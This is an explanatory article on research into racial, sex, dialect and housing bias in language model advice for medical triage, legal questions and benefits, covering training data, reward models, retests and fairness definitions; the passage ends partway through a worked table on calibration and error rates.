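# Bias and harmful stereotypes in language model advice on medicine, law and public policy

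## Where language models advise patients, litigants and officials

Developers train large language models on very large amounts of text to predict and produce text, then train them further to follow instructions. People ask these models whether a symptom needs a doctor, what a landlord may lawfully do and whether they qualify for public support. Hospitals, courts, police forces and public offices have begun to use them for drafting and summaries. The training text contains stereotypes, which are general beliefs about a group that people apply to its individual members. Stereotypes about race, sex, class, illness or dialect can change what a model tells someone, or what an official reads about them. The evidence on how often this happens is mixed. Many recent tests that change only a name or a racial label find little effect, but dialect, disparaging notes, homelessness and a psychiatric history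 still change answers.

Suppose a four-year-old comes to an emergency department with a fever and a day of vomiting. A language model is given the nurse's note and must assign a level on the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). Two versions of the prompt contain the same note, but one ends with a line recording stable permanent housing and the other with a line recording housing instability or homelessness.

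In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested ten models that anyone can download, using prompts built from 352 real paediatric records. The instructions listed housing among the things a model must ignore, but adding a line about it changed the ratings given by Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Compared with its ratings without such a line, the model rated about 18% of the children as less urgent when the line described stable housing and about 16% as more urgent when it described homelessness.

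Under the study's definitions, a child at level 3 is stable but will probably need two or more resources, such as blood tests and a scan, and a child at level 4 will probably need one. A child moved from level 3 to level 4 can expect a longer wait, and the level also affects tests and pain treatment. Undertriage means rating a patient as less urgent than the condition warrants, and overtriage means rating the patient as more urgent. This model gave the housed child the less urgent rating, though readers may have expected the homeless child to receive it. The researchers measured each change from the model's own first answer, which could itself have been wrong, so the result shows that housing changed the rating but not which rating the child needed.

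A counterfactual test gives a model the same case twice, changing only a detail that should not matter, and compares the answers. If the answers differ more than they do when the same prompt is repeated, the detail affected the model's advice.

### From training text to an answer

Developers build a model in stages. In the first, the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) at each point in web pages, books, forums and other documents. After each batch of predictions, the training program slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct tokens more probable. Nothing at this stage separates a medical fact from a common prejudice about a kind of patient, because both help the model predict the next token.

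A pretrained model can continue a text but makes a poor adviser, so the developer gives it instruction training, using examples of requests paired with good responses. In preference training, which comes next, people or other models compare or score answers, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. Companies add specialist material for specialist uses. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) describes working with hundreds of physicians who help write realistic health scenarios and detailed scoring rubrics for them. Raters can easily mark down an insulting answer, but they will find it much harder to notice that two similar patients got slightly different advice unless somebody puts the two answers side by side.

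A language model receives a person's question as part of one long text, after the developer's instructions, the earlier conversation and any attached documents. It computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. Most chat products pick with some randomness, so the same question can produce different advice on different days. Researchers can remove most of that variation by always taking the most probable token, as Aljohani and colleagues did. Researchers can also read the probabilities directly instead of using a written answer. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) compared the probabilities a model assigned to "Yes" and "No".

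The prompt often includes much more than the user has just typed. Since July 2026, American users of ChatGPT have been able to connect their medical records and let the chatbot draw on their medications, laboratory results and recent visits. Any of this can contain an identity signal, which is anything that indicates a person's group to the model, such as a stated label, a name, a dialect or an earlier conversation.

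### Who reads the output, and who decides

The same tilt in an answer does different damage depending on who stands between the model and the outcome.

| Use | First reader | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer health chatbot | The patient | The patient, often alone |
| Emergency triage support | Nurse or doctor | Nurse or doctor |
| Triage inside a patient app | Patient or practice staff | The software for some routes, staff for others |
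| Legal information | Tenant, worker, litigant | The same person, often without a lawyer |
| Drafting for courts and police | Judge, clerk or officer | The official who signs |
| Benefits eligibility | Claimant or caseworker | The agency, if the claimant applies at all |
| Summaries of case files | The professional taking up the case | That professional, working from the summary |

Consumer health advice is by far the best documented of these uses. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026 and found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% use them to help decide whether to see a doctor. KFF's March poll, *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), found that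 32% had sought health information from chatbots in the past year.

Worldwide figures come from the companies. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reported that more than 40 million people a day asked ChatGPT about healthcare in January, and that more than 5% of all messages concerned it. By July the company counted over 300 million people a week with health questions, up from 230 million in January, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), which announced a test where ChatGPT Health underrated more than half of the emergencies, describes the 40 million as daily users of that dedicated health feature. But OpenAI's figure is for ChatGPT as a whole, and the feature was then open only to a limited group.

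OpenAI executives stress that ChatGPT is not intended for diagnosis or treatment, but a quarter of American adults use chatbots for something very close to diagnosis, so testers have to examine a product's actual use as well as its intended one. It also matters who these people are. In the Pew survey, 35% of Black adults and 39% of Hispanic adults were chatbot health users, compared with 29% of White adults. Use was lower among lower-income adults (28%) than upper-income adults (48%), yet 22% of all adults said that one reason they asked a chatbot was that it cost little or nothing. KFF likewise found that trouble affording or reaching care plays a part, particularly for younger adults. People who ask a chatbot because a doctor costs too much have no doctor to catch a bad answer.

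Emergency departments are at an earlier stage. Much of the research tests models on past cases, so the answers don't affect any patient's care. Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, evaluated several models on the records of 39,375 patients at a university hospital in Thessaloniki. Benning, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models*, also used real triage data, and note that evidence from real clinical settings remains limited. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* describes one of the pilots, which ran for four weeks in one large emergency department. The system fitted in safely, but clinicians used it less and less. The decision software that emergency departments use is mostly of an older kind. In *Real-World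 Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, a 2026 systematic review, the most common method was the random forest, which combines many simple decision trees, and only a couple of studies used language models.

England is moving triage from the hospital to the patient's phone. According to NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times*, a tool in the NHS App asks questions that adapt to the patient's replies, then either directs the patient to a service (a GP, a pharmacy, an emergency department or self-care) or gives clinicians the information they need to set priorities. A trial at one practice in Sussex cut telephone queues by 29%. NHS England plans to reach more than 200,000 patients within twelve months and every user of the app by April 2028. It does not specify whether the tool uses a language model,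 so a tester would have to establish that first. The two routes also need separate tests, because a clinician sees the case when the tool passes on information, but possibly nobody does when it directs the patient to a service. The University of Oxford describes another system, Intelligent Navigation, that only passes information to practice staff. Patients type their symptoms, and staff receive a summary that also draws on the health record.

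Most clinicians will probably first use language models for summaries and notes. NHS England is supporting a national rollout of tools that record consultations and produce a transcript and clinical summary, beginning with outpatient appointments. In a pilot at St George's Hospital in London, they saved emergency clinicians an average of 47 minutes a shift. More than 500,000 NHS staff are also getting Microsoft Copilot, a general assistant for drafting documents and analysing data. Researchers are still studying the harder task of condensing a patient's whole history. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026) had emergency physicians compare one-sentence summaries by models and by doctors for 99 visits, without knowing which was which. In all these cases a person makes the decision, but they base it on the summary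 and will seldom check the full record for what the model left out.

In law and policing, the safeguard is the official who signs the document. The body-camera maker Axon has sold Draft One to American police forces since 2024. The software drafts an incident report from the camera's audio, and the officer edits and signs it. Prosecutors, defence lawyers and judges then rely on that report. In January 2023 a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, asked ChatGPT whether an autistic child was exempt from fees for therapy, and quoted the answers in the ruling. Tenants, litigants and benefit claimants who ask a chatbot for advice have no official to check the answer. A claimant wrongly told they are ineligible may give up before any official hears of the case, so these errors are hard to count. The European Union's AI Act lists assistance to judges, decisions on public benefits and emergency triage among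 its high-risk uses.

Kearney and colleagues tested whether language models answer the same question differently for different users. They wrote yes-or-no questions about symptoms, legal rights and eligibility for US government benefits, and included every relevant fact in the benefits questions. They then varied only the text before each question, which was a real conversation between a person and a chatbot. These conversations came from a collection of 8,011, held with 1,396 people whose sex, ethnicity and age were recorded. Both models tested, Llama3 (70 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (32 billion), gave different answers depending on whose conversation came before the question. Llama3's answers showed a statistically significant difference between Black and White users on slightly under half of the medical questions, and it was generally more likely to advise Black users to seek care.

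Those shares need careful reading because the researchers deliberately chose the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain, where small influences are easiest to detect. Each comparison also draws on thousands of conversations, so even very small effects can be statistically significant. Across whole sets of yes-or-no questions, the average shifts by sex and ethnicity were at most around a tenth of a log-odds unit, enough to move a 50% chance of "yes" to about 52 or 53%. A single user would not notice a shift that small, but a service that answers millions of people would still give different advice to different groups.

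### Unequal decisions and stereotyped text

Two kinds of harm occur in these uses. An unequal decision is a recommendation, ranking or eligibility answer that changes with group membership when it should not. Stereotyped text describes a group or its members by a stereotype, whether or not a decision follows.

Biased decisions and stereotyped language can occur separately. The triage model at the start returned only a level from 1 to 5, so it could not use an offensive phrase, but its ratings still changed with the child's housing. Conversely, a model might give two patients the same urgency and tests while writing that one "reports" pain and the other "claims" it. To catch both problems, a tester has to check the wording as well as compare the decisions.

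When a language model writes a summary, stereotyped wording can lead to an unequal decision by the doctor, caseworker or judge who relies on it. Comparing the model's decisions across groups would not detect this bias, because the model makes no decisions when it summarizes.

### The care-management algorithm

Health software gave biased advice before language model chatbots arrived. In the 2010s, many US health systems used a commercial algorithm to pick patients for care management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and make appointments easier to get. The algorithm, which was not a language model, calculated a risk score from insurance claims, and patients with high scores could enter the programme.

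In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm used to select patients for extra help. Its developers had trained it to predict what each patient would cost, assuming that sicker people cost more. But American health care spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. The algorithm therefore predicted Black patients' lower spending correctly but underestimated how much care they needed. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

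Race was not among the algorithm's inputs, so changing the race on a patient's file would not have changed the score, and the algorithm would have passed a counterfactual test on race. The researchers found the bias by comparing the scores with how ill the patients were according to their records. Aljohani and colleagues draw a parallel with triage, where insurance status, earlier emergency visits and unstable housing can each act as a proxy, a detail that is not itself a protected trait but reveals or stands in for one.

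The remedy in the 2019 case, training the algorithm to predict illness instead of cost, was easy to state. A language model has no comparable single target to replace, because it learned its associations from all of its training text.

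## Tracing a stereotype from training data to advice

The most direct way to show that training text causes biased advice would be to change the text, retrain the model and compare the answers. But pretraining a large model costs too much for most researchers, and the leading companies keep their training data private. Most of the evidence therefore covers one stage of training at a time. Some of it comes from experiments, and some only from a resemblance between a model's output and its training text.

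*Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) comes fairly close to directly testing how training data affects advice. It introduced a healthcare corpus of 89 billion tokens and compared models trained on it with models trained on general web text, using questions about opioid prescriptions. The healthcare models overprescribed for American Indian or Alaska Native patients and for Middle Eastern or North African patients, and underprescribed for elderly patients. The models trained on web text showed different patterns. The choice of corpus seems to affect which groups get different answers. But network design also mattered, often unpredictably, so a developer could not have inferred these biases from the corpus in advance.

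### Diseases and groups in the training text

A corpus can give a distorted picture of medicine even if every sentence in it is true, because some groups appear next to some diseases far more often than others. *Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024) measured this in The Pile, a public 825-gigabyte collection of English text, by counting how often 89 diseases appeared within 250 tokens of words for six racial or ethnic groups and three genders. Words for white people appeared most often for 87 of the 89 diseases, while words for Indigenous people and Pacific Islanders consistently appeared least often. Official US statistics gave usable prevalence figures for only 15 of the diseases, and in those figures Indigenous people often had the highest rates.

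The counts are rough. A search for "white" also finds mentions of white blood cells, and the researchers gave up on software that separates the two meanings because it ran too slowly on so much text. The counts also don't distinguish passages that say a disease is common in a group from those that say it is rare.

To measure the models' own associations, Chen and colleagues wrote ten sentence templates stating that patients with a given disease usually belong to a given group. They compared the scores that a model assigned to the different versions, which gave a ranking of groups for each disease. They then compared this ranking with the counts in the text and with real prevalence, using Kendall's tau:

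τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Here n is the number of groups, C is the number of pairs of groups that the two rankings put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score −1, and unrelated rankings score about 0. Five groups make ten pairs, so a model that orders seven of the pairs correctly scores 0.4.

The rankings produced by the Pythia and Mamba models, which were trained only on The Pile, showed almost no agreement with real prevalence at any model size. They usually matched counts of neighbouring words in The Pile better than they matched real prevalence, especially for gender, but for race the match with the counts was still poor. The models ranked Hispanic people second from bottom for almost every disease, whereas the counts put Indigenous people there for 86 of the 89 diseases. Chen and colleagues write in their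 introduction that the models' associations align with the text, but these results support only the weaker claim that the word counts explain part of the rankings.

Widely used models did no better. Across versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen1.5, no score against real prevalence exceeded 0.35, and the median was −0.05. These models are now at least two years old. Also, a model that ranks such sentences badly might still give the right prevalence figures when asked.

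A false statement in the corpus can lead to bad advice more directly than a skewed count does. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *How does my language model understand clinical text?*, searched major pretraining corpora for clinical jargon and found that a non-negligible portion of documents support disputed medical claims, which models can then repeat.

### Filters and African American English

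Developers filter web text before training to remove pages in other languages, offensive pages and pages that look badly written. These filters can also remove text written in a dialect. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) searched 12 public corpora for African American English, a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak. A classifier labelled between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents as African American English in most of the corpora, and 0.0009% in one that keeps only educational text. These percentages do not measure how much the filters removed.

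Even these figures may be too high. When native speakers checked texts that the classifier had flagged in C4, a corpus built from web pages, they found features of the dialect in fewer than half. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or rappers' names. But the classifier was trained on Twitter posts, so it may also have missed the dialect in other kinds of writing.

C4 is available with and without filtering by a block list of offensive terms, so comparing the two versions shows the causal effect of this one crude filter. By the researchers' counts, the block list cut the number of documents classed as African American English from 447,032 to 280,604, or about 37%, while cutting the whole corpus by about 8%. The researchers also ran 16 automated filters on web texts in African American English and in the mainstream English associated with White Americans, and 13 were more likely to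 remove the African American English texts. Most of the filters removed transcripts of natural conversation less often than song lyrics or tweets. But few such transcripts are online, so the choice of sources may matter more than the filters.

The African American English that remains in C4 after filtering often represents the dialect poorly. The annotators thought 51% of the filtered texts with features of the dialect were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of those did not look human-written, and others came from company social media accounts imitating the dialect to sell something. About 12% of the documents the classifier had picked out shared substantial passages with hip hop lyrics. The annotators also judged that roughly a quarter of the texts they rated reinforced stereotypes, though their agreement on this was no better than chance.

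A model trained on such a corpus is trained on few examples of the dialect, and some of those are caricatures. Deas and colleagues examined corpora and filters, not the answers of models trained on those corpora, so any claim that the dialect's speakers get worse advice as a result is an inference.

### Reward models and African American English

People cannot compare every answer a model produces during preference training, so many developers train a second system, a reward model, on a sample of human comparisons and use it to score the answers. Any error in the reward model feeds into training each time it scores an answer.

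In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 public reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They converted the prompts and both answers into African American English, using rules that speakers of the dialect had checked, then counted how often the better answer still scored higher. Accuracy fell for all 17 models, by 1 to 7 percentage points, with an average of 4. The fall was statistically significant for 12 models.

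One prompt was a request for help with blood test results. When the answers were in mainstream English, a reward model gave the higher score to one that warned of the system's limits and recommended a health professional. When the researchers converted the answers into African American English, the same model gave the higher score to one that cheerfully offered to review the results. The reward models also tended to score a mainstream reply above a dialect reply when the prompt itself was in African American English.

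The main weakness of this study is the converted text. Speakers had rated the output of one set of rules as faithful in meaning but only moderately natural, so some of the errors may come from odd wording. When the researchers scored pairs of texts that people had written, with no prompt attached, the bias against the dialect largely disappeared. Six reward models gave significantly higher scores to the mainstream version, and nine to the African American English version. Mire and colleagues point out that these texts, mostly from social media, are unlike the material that reward models normally score. The 4-point figure therefore measures scoring errors on converted text, not a 4% drop in the quality of advice to Black users. Measuring such a drop would require training a model with these scores and then testing its answers.

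### Why training corrects open prejudice first

Raters notice an insult more easily than a subtle difference in advice. As a result, preference training can teach a model to respond carefully when a prompt mentions race without changing the model's associations between a group and indirect signs of it, such as an occupation or a way of speaking. Training is unlikely to weaken such an association if no example penalises it.

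*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) summarises two earlier findings that fit this account. Hofmann and colleagues found that models trained with human feedback described African Americans favourably when the prompt named race, but judged them negatively when only dialect implied it. Bai and colleagues found little or no bias in GPT-4 on standard tests but significant bias on indirect ones. In Haq and Saldías's own experiment, two open models refused more often when a user claimed to be Black, and almost never when the request was in dialect. The models were completing sentences from Wikipedia, so the experiment is evidence that explicit words trigger caution, but it did not test medical or legal advice.

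Chen and colleagues ran a cleaner test by comparing the same model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, before and after the extra training. Supervised training on example answers and one method of preference training both left the model's ranking of racial groups for each disease almost unchanged. The ranking changed more in the chat version, which Meta had trained with human feedback, but no version moved closer to real prevalence. The comparison showed what later training did to associations from pretraining, though the researchers measured sentence scores rather than advice.

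### False beliefs about Black patients' bodies

Physicians in 19th-century America wrote that Black people had thicker skulls and less sensitive nervous systems, and slave owners used such ideas to justify slavery. Some people who treat patients still hold versions of these beliefs. *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations* (Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues, 2016) reports a study in which 222 white US medical students and residents rated 15 statements about biological differences between Black and white people, 11 of them false. About half marked at least one false statement as possibly, probably or definitely true, although the average trainee accepted only about 12% of the false statements.

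The trainees also read two mock cases, one with a Black patient and one with a White patient, and rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10. Those who accepted more of the false statements rated the Black patient's pain about half a point lower than the White patient's and recommended treatment less accurately. Those who accepted few rated the Black patient's pain about half a point higher and showed no bias in treatment. Hoffman and colleagues measured the beliefs but did not change them, so the study links belief to judgment but does not prove that one caused the other.

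Seven years later, in *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude on some of the same ideas. They added questions about kidney and lung function, for which doctors had long used formulas that adjusted for race. They asked each of nine questions five times, and two physicians checked every answer for debunked claims.

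| Idea | Trainees who accepted it, by stage of training (Hoffman and colleagues) | Chatbots in 2023 (Omiye and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Black people have thicker skin | 22% to 42% | All four gave false information |
| White people have larger brains | 0% to 2% | All four rejected it |
| Black people feel less pain | 0% to 14% (as "less sensitive nerve endings") | GPT-4 rejected it in every run; Claude sometimes gave a biological explanation |
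| Kidney estimates need adjusting for race | Not asked | All four had failures |
| Normal lung capacity depends on race | Not asked | All four had failures, but only when the question named race |

The chatbots answered correctly about brain size, which almost no trainee had got wrong, but incorrectly about skin thickness, the subject of the trainees' most common false belief. Shared sources could explain the match. Omiye and colleagues suggest that human feedback may have corrected the models' answers on sensitive subjects where the misinformation is well known, which would fit the idea that training fixes open prejudice first. They could not check this because the companies had not disclosed how they trained the models.

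The kidney answers probably come from outdated medical sources. Doctors estimate how well the kidneys filter blood from age, sex and the level of creatinine, a waste product. A standard formula from 2009 also multiplied the result by about 1.16 for Black patients, which made their kidneys look healthier. A 2021 version dropped the adjustment, but older textbooks and web pages still include it. A model trained on them can repeat advice that was once official, and two of the chatbots defended the adjustment with a false claim about Black people's muscle mass.

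### Retests on later models

*Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race* (Deb and Rodman, 2024) repeated the 2016 experiment on Gemini Pro and GPT-4 in March 2024, giving the models the age, sex and stage of training of each original trainee. Gemini Pro accepted 24% of the false statements, GPT-4 accepted 9%, and the trainees had accepted 12%. Overall, pain ratings did not differ by the patient's race. When the researchers analysed people and models together, more false beliefs were associated with lower odds of a high pain rating for Black patients, but the estimate is very imprecise (odds ratio 0.09, 95% interval 0.01 to 0.64).

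The kidney adjustment proved stubborn. *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, which collected faulty answers from versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, again found racial bias in estimates of kidney function. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, then measured its size. They invented 20,000 patients with random combinations of age, sex, creatinine and race, asked three models for a kidney estimate for each, and fitted an equation of the same form as the medical formula to the answers. In simplified form:

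log(estimate) = terms for creatinine, age and sex + log(ε) × Black

Here "Black" is 1 for a Black patient and 0 for a White one, so ε is the factor by which the model multiplies its estimate for a Black patient. It was 1.153 for GPT-4, 1.227 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.008 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4's estimates were therefore 15.3% higher for Black patients than for otherwise identical White patients.

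Because the researchers assigned race at random, they could show that the word in the prompt caused the number to change. The source of the models' adjustment can only be inferred. GPT-4's factor is so close to the 1.159 of the 2009 formula that the formula is the likely source, but Claude's is well above it, so simple recall cannot fully explain Claude's adjustment. Han and colleagues also found that refuted racial assumptions persisted in estimates of lung function. All three models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may answer differently.

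Newer models have done well on tests of bias in pain management. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested 17 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini. None of the 1,386 comparisons showed a difference by race or sex after statistical correction, and any differences in pain ratings were smaller than one point on a ten-point scale. The opioid results were less precise, as a smaller test of four models could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points.

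Young and Matthews had expected patients' names to reveal a bias that explicit racial labels hid, but they found none. For pain ratings, at least, that counts against the idea that preference training only hides a prejudice that any indirect cue will expose. The two also note that GPT-2 and GPT-3, which came before preference training, did treat patients differently by race and gender in an earlier pain test, so models can evidently learn the disparity from text alone. The newer models also differ from GPT-2 and GPT-3 in size and training data, so preference training may not be what removed the disparity.

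A model that rates pain even-handedly may still repeat the old claims about skin or kidneys. Anyone testing a current model should ask about each claim directly and several times, with and without mentioning race, because the 2023 chatbots gave race-based answers about lungs only when the question mentioned race.

### Representations of sex and race inside the model

All the tests of models so far compare inputs with outputs. Ngo, Bazoge and colleagues (2026) looked for stored stereotypes this way in *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health*. They took 958 social histories from the notes of a French university hospital, removed the grammatical signs of gender and asked nine models to rate each patient's gender from 1 (female) to 7 (male), with 4 for "uncertain". Most models associated manual work with men, and clerical work, service work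 and homemaking with women. Three models adapted for medicine leaned the same way as the general models they came from, but slightly more strongly.

Several of the nine people who did the same task on a sample of the notes made similar guesses. This correlational evidence shows which details go with which guesses, but it does not show whether a model that guesses a patient's sex on request also uses the guess when it gives advice. Ngo and colleagues do give an example of the danger, in which a model suggested menstrual problems as a diagnosis for a patient whose record stated that he was male.

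Activation patching tests whether a specific part of a model affects its output. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers computes numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers run one prompt, such as one about a woman, and save the activations from one layer. They then run a second prompt about a man and replace that layer's activations with the saved ones. If the model now writes about a woman, the layer carried information about sex that the model used in its answer.

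*Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) applied this method to OLMo-7B-Instruct, a small open model, as it wrote descriptions of imaginary patients. Patching a single layer near the middle of the network consistently changed the patient's gender in the text. The researchers could also locate gender information in the model when it described patients with conditions that affect only one sex, such as prostate cancer and pre-eclampsia, a complication of pregnancy. They then used the patches to study bias in two other clinical tasks.

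This evidence is causal, unlike the word counts in The Pile, because changing the representation changed the text. However, a change of gender in a description does not show that a treatment recommendation would also change, and patching cannot show which training documents produced the representation. Race was harder to locate because information about it was spread over several tokens and over early and middle layers. Patching one layer may therefore change a patient's sex reliably but miss much of what the model encodes about race.

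## Deciding which differences between groups are harmful

Doctors ask about a patient's sex because it affects which diseases are likely and which drugs are safe, so a model is not biased merely because it encodes sex. Before running a counterfactual test, a tester therefore has to decide whether the detail being varied can legitimately change the answer, and why.

| Detail | Question | May the answer change? | Grounds |
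|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy | What could be causing this abdominal pain? | Yes | Pregnancy adds possible causes, some of them dangerous |
| Sex | What is the likeliest cause of this young adult's headache and blurred vision? | Yes | One cause is at least five times as common in women |
| Sex | How soon does that patient need to be seen? | No | The likely causes can do lasting harm in either sex |
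| Race | How much pain relief does this broken leg need? | No | There is no clinical reason for a difference |
| Age | Does this person qualify for a state pension? | Yes | The law sets an age |
| Nationality | Does this person need a visa? | Yes | Immigration law turns on nationality |

In *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) gave three models the same account of headache, blurred vision and morning nausea, symptoms that suggest raised pressure inside the skull, and changed only the patient's age and sex. One possible cause, idiopathic intracranial hypertension, mostly affects women of childbearing age, so a model may reasonably name it more often for a young woman. But the condition can permanently destroy a patient's sight, and Wong argues that these symptoms need urgent investigation whatever the cause. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended an emergency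 department in 97% of runs for a 25-year-old man and 7% for a woman of the same age. GPT-5.4-mini did so in 67% and 7% of runs, and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 23% and 0%. At age 65 the gap disappeared in all three models.

Wong attributes the gap to the diagnosis, but the results only partly support this. Claude mentioned the condition in every run for both the man and the woman at age 25. At age 38, it usually gave the woman this diagnosis but still sent her to an emergency department every time. The experiment also used only one set of symptoms, and no clinician judged which referral was right.

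### Asking clinicians which details matter

The simplest precaution against mistaking a justified difference for bias is to leave out cases where the demographic detail plainly matters. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) excluded obstetric cases from an audit that swapped patients' gender, and left another 22 sex-linked cases out of the paired comparisons.

Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, removed cases containing gender-specific medical terms, then rewrote the rest to change the patient's gender or tone of voice. Physicians judged both the original and rewritten cases, but none saw two versions of the same case. The researchers then repeated their analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority recommendation was the same for both versions. On these cases, the physicians' accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on average, while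 GPT-4o's fell by 3.6 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 13. The physicians' agreement is good evidence that the rewriting should not have mattered, though a yes-or-no recommendation can stay the same even when a rewrite changes something clinically relevant.

Experts sometimes disagree about which details should change an answer. Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases in Large Language Models*, showed raters pairs of medical questions that differed in a patient's identity or circumstances, and asked whether the ideal answers should differ. Health equity experts said yes more often than physicians did. A test report should therefore state who judged whether the answers should differ, as well as what they decided.

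### When identical treatment is the mistake

In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 treated any difference between groups as unfair. They argue that this approach is often wrong. For example, the US military draft has applied to men but not women, and a shop that bans headwear may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap. A model that ignores group membership will get questions about such rules wrong.

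Wang and colleagues wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions, half of which call for distinguishing between two groups and half for treating them alike. They scored each model in two ways:

difference awareness = correct distinctions / all questions that call for a distinction

contextual awareness = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + distinctions where none was called for)

A model that distinguishes the groups in 600 of the 1,000 questions where it should, but also in 200 of the 1,000 where it should not, scores 0.6 for difference awareness and 0.75 for contextual awareness. In tests of ten models in late 2024, Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on established fairness tests but rarely exceeded 0.75 on the new ones. Telling models to avoid bias usually made their difference awareness worse. Some models that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation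 changed their answer when told to be fair.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that four of the benchmark's eight sets of questions depend on values. Testers will interpret the score differently if they disagree with the answer key, for example about whether employers should make a special effort to recruit Black management analysts. The benchmark also leaves out medical reasons for treating groups differently.

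Developers who accept the argument for difference awareness still have to decide which differences are legitimate. Without a stated clinical or legal reason for each exception to equal treatment, they could defend almost any disparity as awareness of a real difference. *Bias in medical AI* warns against adjusting for race on the basis of an association alone, since race may only be a proxy for poverty or deprivation. Even a stated reason can be wrong. For example, the race adjustment in the old formula for estimating kidney function could delay Black patients' specialist referrals and transplants, according to *Critical Appraisal for Racial and Ethnic Equity in Clinical Prediction Models Extension*.

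American employment law also requires a justification for rules that disadvantage one group. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes a 1971 Supreme Court case about a company that promoted only employees with a high school diploma, which ruled out many Black workers. The Court found the rule discriminatory because a diploma had little to do with doing the job well. If the job had required one, the disparity would have been legal.

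Models are not yet reliable enough to decide for themselves when groups should be treated differently. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prompted ten models to decide whether a question called for different treatment before answering it. This gave the best difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set. But in one set, about recruiting underrepresented groups, five models classified every question as calling for different treatment, when only half did. GPT-5.6 Luna classified 97% of the questions in that set this way, but only 11% of those in a set on cultural appropriation, where the correct share was also half.

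### Four definitions of fairness

A tester who has decided which details may matter can still define fair treatment in several ways. Suppose a model estimates the probability S that a patient needs emergency care, then either refers the patient (D = 1) or does not (D = 0). Y is 1 if the patient needs emergency care and 0 otherwise. P_A and P_B are proportions within groups A and B, and x is everything in the case except group membership.

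| Definition | Formula | Meaning in triage |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer for matched cases | D(x, A) = D(x, B) | Changing only the group never changes the referral |
| Equal rates across groups | P_A(D = 1) = P_B(D = 1) | The model refers the same share of each group |
| Equal error rates | P_A(D = 1 given Y = 0) = P_B(D = 1 given Y = 0), and P_A(D = 0 given Y = 1) = P_B(D = 0 given Y = 1) | Needless referrals and missed emergencies are equally common in both groups |
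| Calibration | P_A(Y = 1 given S = s) = P_B(Y = 1 given S = s) = s | Of the patients rated at 10% in either group, 10% need emergency care |

A counterfactual test checks only the first definition, and it doesn't require knowing the right answer. Checking error rates or calibration requires knowing which patients needed emergency care. Equal referral rates are easy to measure but a poor goal for triage if one group arrives sicker than the other.

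### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

Suppose 30% of patients in group A and 20% in group B need emergency care. A model rates every patient's risk as 60% or 10% and refers those rated at 60%. It is perfectly calibrated in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients who need emergency care | 300 | 200 |
| Rated 60% and referred | 400 | 200 |
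| Emergencies among those referred | 240 (60%) | 120 (60%) |
| Rated 10% and not referred | 600 | 800 |
| Emergencies among those not referred | 60 (10%) | 80 (10%) |
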